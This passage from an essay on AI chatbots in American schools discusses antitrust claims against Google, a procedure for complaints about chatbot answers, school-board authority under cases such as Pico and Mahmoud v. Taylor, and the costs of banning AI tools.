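Republicans have also shown interest. *Hawley, Blumenthal Press Google on AI Risks in Schools* (Keith, 2026) reports that a senator from each party questioned the company in late October, before it announced the Search policy. Chris Mufarrige, the FTC's head of consumer protection, told senators on 1 December that the agency was taking the matter "very, very seriously", but he wouldn't say whether it had opened an investigation, according to *Google Sued by Parents Trying to Keep AI Out of Schools* (Claims Journal, 2026).

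Under American competition law, a company with market power in one product may break the law by making customers take another with it. The government or a rival first has to show that there are two products. Google's technical description of AI and Search as one product is therefore also a legal defence. Microsoft made a similar argument about its web browser in the 1990s, and the computer scientist Edward Felten testified for the government with a program that removed the browser's functions from Windows. The Los Angeles filter could be modest evidence of the same kind. But courts have been cautious about integrated software, and the harm is harder to measure because schools pay nothing for Search.

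### Contesting one answer

Nearly all these disputes are about whether pupils should get AI at all. A district that keeps the chatbot but objects to its account of the Civil War needs a different procedure, and could adapt the one used for textbooks.

In 2015 a fifteen-year-old in Pearland, Texas, sent his mother a photograph of a page in his geography textbook, where a caption said that the Atlantic slave trade had brought millions of "workers" from Africa to American plantations. His mother, Roni Dean-Burren, posted it online. Within days the publisher, McGraw-Hill, promised to rewrite the caption in the digital edition and the next printing, and it later offered schools stickers or replacement copies. The correction required only one pupil's photograph of a page that everyone could check.

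Most American districts also have a formal process for complaints about books. A parent fills in a form, a committee of teachers, librarians and parents reads the whole work, and the parent who complained can appeal to the school board. The American Library Association advises schools to keep the book available during this process.

The same form would work for a chatbot with a few changes. The complainant would attach the full conversation, the date and the name of the product. Staff would then put the same question to the chatbot repeatedly from a test account with that pupil's settings. If one reply in five has the fault, 14 attempts give about a 96 percent chance of seeing it at least once:

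1 − 0.8¹⁴ = 0.956

If the committee tests the model 20 times without seeing the fault, the fault could still occur in as many as 14 percent of answers, at the 95 percent confidence level. The committee should therefore keep complaints it can't confirm, because five families reporting the same fault are better evidence than another 20 runs.

If the fault is an error or unequal treatment, the district should ask the supplier to fix it for everyone. If the complaint is about emphasis, the district should first try to change the answer locally.

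Where the product allows it, the district can write a **local system prompt** with instructions such as "When a pupil asks why the Civil War began, quote from a seceding state's declaration before you summarise what historians think." This changes what the pupil reads first without changing the model's training. Staff should run the audit's paired questions before and after adding an instruction, since an instruction about one topic can change answers on others. Ten such instructions are manageable, but two hundred would be hard to keep organised.

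**Sources from the curriculum.** The district can give the model the state's history standards and a set of documents, and tell it to answer from those and cite them. Germany's school service already lets teachers attach their own documents to exercises. A pupil who doubts an answer can then open the page it came from. The model may still fall back on its training when the documents don't cover a question. Whoever picks the documents also has considerable influence, though parents can at least read the list.

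**Comments on the behaviour specification.** OpenAI has changed wording in its Model Spec after public consultation, so a district could tell the company how its rules work in a classroom. It could start with the Independence Day example, where a history teacher may want the reply that OpenAI rejected. But any change would affect everyone who uses OpenAI's models, not only that district's pupils. Comments are therefore better suited to asking OpenAI to let schools choose some of the model's behaviour themselves.

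There doesn't seem to be a public case of a school district getting a company to change a model's answer on a contested subject. Estonia came closest, but its requests were about how ChatGPT teaches and how well it handles Estonian language and culture. They don't seem to have involved a dispute over a particular answer.

Others have succeeded in getting a supplier to change its model. In February 2024 users found that Gemini was generating images of racially diverse Nazi soldiers, and within days Google stopped it from generating pictures of people. In the same month a user in India received an answer from Gemini stating that some experts had described Prime Minister Narendra Modi's policies as fascist. A government minister said this broke Indian law, and Google said it had moved quickly to address the problem. The ministry then told companies to get its permission before offering unreliable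 AI models to the public, but dropped the demand two weeks later. Both episodes show that a company can change an answer quickly when it wants to. However, Google was responding to a worldwide outcry and a national government, and a district with 1,500 pupils cannot count on the support of either.

### Who may decide

American states generally let elected school boards decide the details of the curriculum, within state standards. A board can choose a history book, drop it and tell teachers what to cover. It can almost certainly do the same with a chatbot that teachers assign for classwork, unless the state legislature has decided otherwise.

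In practice the board doesn't always make the decision. Frederick County's board voted, but Dale reports that the ban in Los Angeles surprised the school board as well as parents. Deciding without the board may be a sensible way to handle an urgent safety problem, but it would be a poor way to settle how a model describes the causes of a war.

The Supreme Court's main case on removing school materials is *Board of Education v. Pico* (1982). A school board in Island Trees, New York, had removed several books from its school libraries, including Kurt Vonnegut's *Slaughterhouse-Five*, and pupils sued. The pupils won the right to a trial, but the justices could not agree on why. William Brennan, joined by three other justices in most of his reasoning, thought that a board may not remove library books simply because it dislikes their ideas. His example of an unconstitutional removal was a Democratic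 board removing every book written by or in favour of Republicans. The fifth vote came from a justice who wanted more facts before deciding the constitutional question, so Brennan's reasoning never became binding.

Brennan also distinguished the library, where pupils choose what to read, from the curriculum, where he accepted that boards have much wider discretion. A chatbot is part of the curriculum when a teacher assigns it for an essay on secession, but it works more like a library when a pupil asks it something out of curiosity at lunchtime. A board that turned off all AI because of safety concerns would have a strong legal position in both cases, but one that told the chatbot never to present one party's arguments would risk a lawsuit over the lunchtime questions.

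The pupils might well lose. In May 2025 the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi ruled in *Little v. Llano County* that readers can't use a right to receive information to challenge a public library's removal of books. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision. No court appears to have ruled on a school's instructions to an AI model.

Parents gained a stronger right in *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025). Schools in Montgomery County, Maryland, had introduced storybooks with gay and transgender characters and stopped letting families opt out. Parents of several faiths sued, and the Supreme Court held, six to three, that they were likely to win. Until the case ended, the schools had to notify these parents before using the books and excuse their children from those lessons.

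This is difficult to apply to a chatbot because its answers vary, unlike the text of a storybook. If each pupil in a district of 50,000 asks 500 questions a year, the model writes 25 million answers that nobody can show to parents beforehand. A district could tell parents which lessons will use the chatbot and their topics, then offer an alternative such as a printed reading. Letting religious families opt out of the tool entirely might be safer still.

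The ruling rests on religious freedom, so it wouldn't help a parent whose only objection to the chatbot is political. Courts have generally refused to give parents a broader constitutional right to shape what a public school teaches, which is one reason the Section 1983 claim against Google looks difficult. An opt-out also protects only the child who uses it, so if 3 percent of families opt out, the other 97 percent still get the supplier's default.

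### When the board has a slant of its own

A school board that rewrites a chatbot's instructions may replace the company's slant with its own. This is a serious objection, because boards have removed books for partisan reasons, and the Indian episode shows how readily a government treats an unwelcome answer as illegal. El Salvador's government promised an AI tutor that would reflect the country's values, and the government would decide what those values were.

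Aldahoul and colleagues detected persuasion only from models told to take a side, which gives the worry some experimental support. A board that writes a point of view into the system prompt could therefore influence its pupils much more than the company's mild, accidental slant did.

Local control still has two advantages. A board's mistakes affect only its own district, and the roughly 13,000 districts in the United States differ in their politics. Voters can also remove board members. These advantages do little for a pupil in a county where nearly everyone agrees with the board, and they mostly disappear when a state or national government writes the instructions for every school.

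The case for local control depends on what the board is allowed to change. Pupils can still reach their own conclusions if the board tells the model to quote documents, give the best argument on each side or ask for evidence, but not if it tells the model which conclusion to favour. A district could limit itself to the first kind of instruction, publish its instructions in full, and run the same paired-question audit on its own version that it demands for the supplier's. If the gap in how the model treats the two sides grows after the board's changes, the board has added slant, even if it didn't mean to.

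Some slant in emphasis would remain whatever a board chose, so the most the board can do is make its choice in a public meeting, where residents can object.

### What refusal may cost

A ban removes useful tools along with harmful ones. Janice Jackson, a former head of Chicago's schools, told Axios that technology can help teachers adapt lessons for pupils with special needs and those still learning English. Some parents in Frederick County feared that a ban extending through high school would leave their children less prepared for college.

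Axios notes that research on whether AI helps pupils learn is mixed. Some studies have found that personalised AI tutors can improve learning, while other research has linked writing essays with AI to weaker critical thinking.

How much a district loses by banning the AI probably depends on how its schools would have used it. The district may lose little if pupils would have used a chatbot on their own to finish their homework, but more if teachers would have built a good tutor into their lessons.

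Bans on school devices may also widen gaps between families, since a pupil with a paid chatbot and an attentive parent at home loses less than a pupil who has only the school laptop.

A district can allow some uses of AI and not others. It could allow an AI tutor in maths lessons, where value choices are rare, and keep open-ended chatbots out of history homework until it has tested them. New York could learn more from the high school pilots it still permits if it chose the participating classes by lottery and compared them with the other classes at the end of the year.
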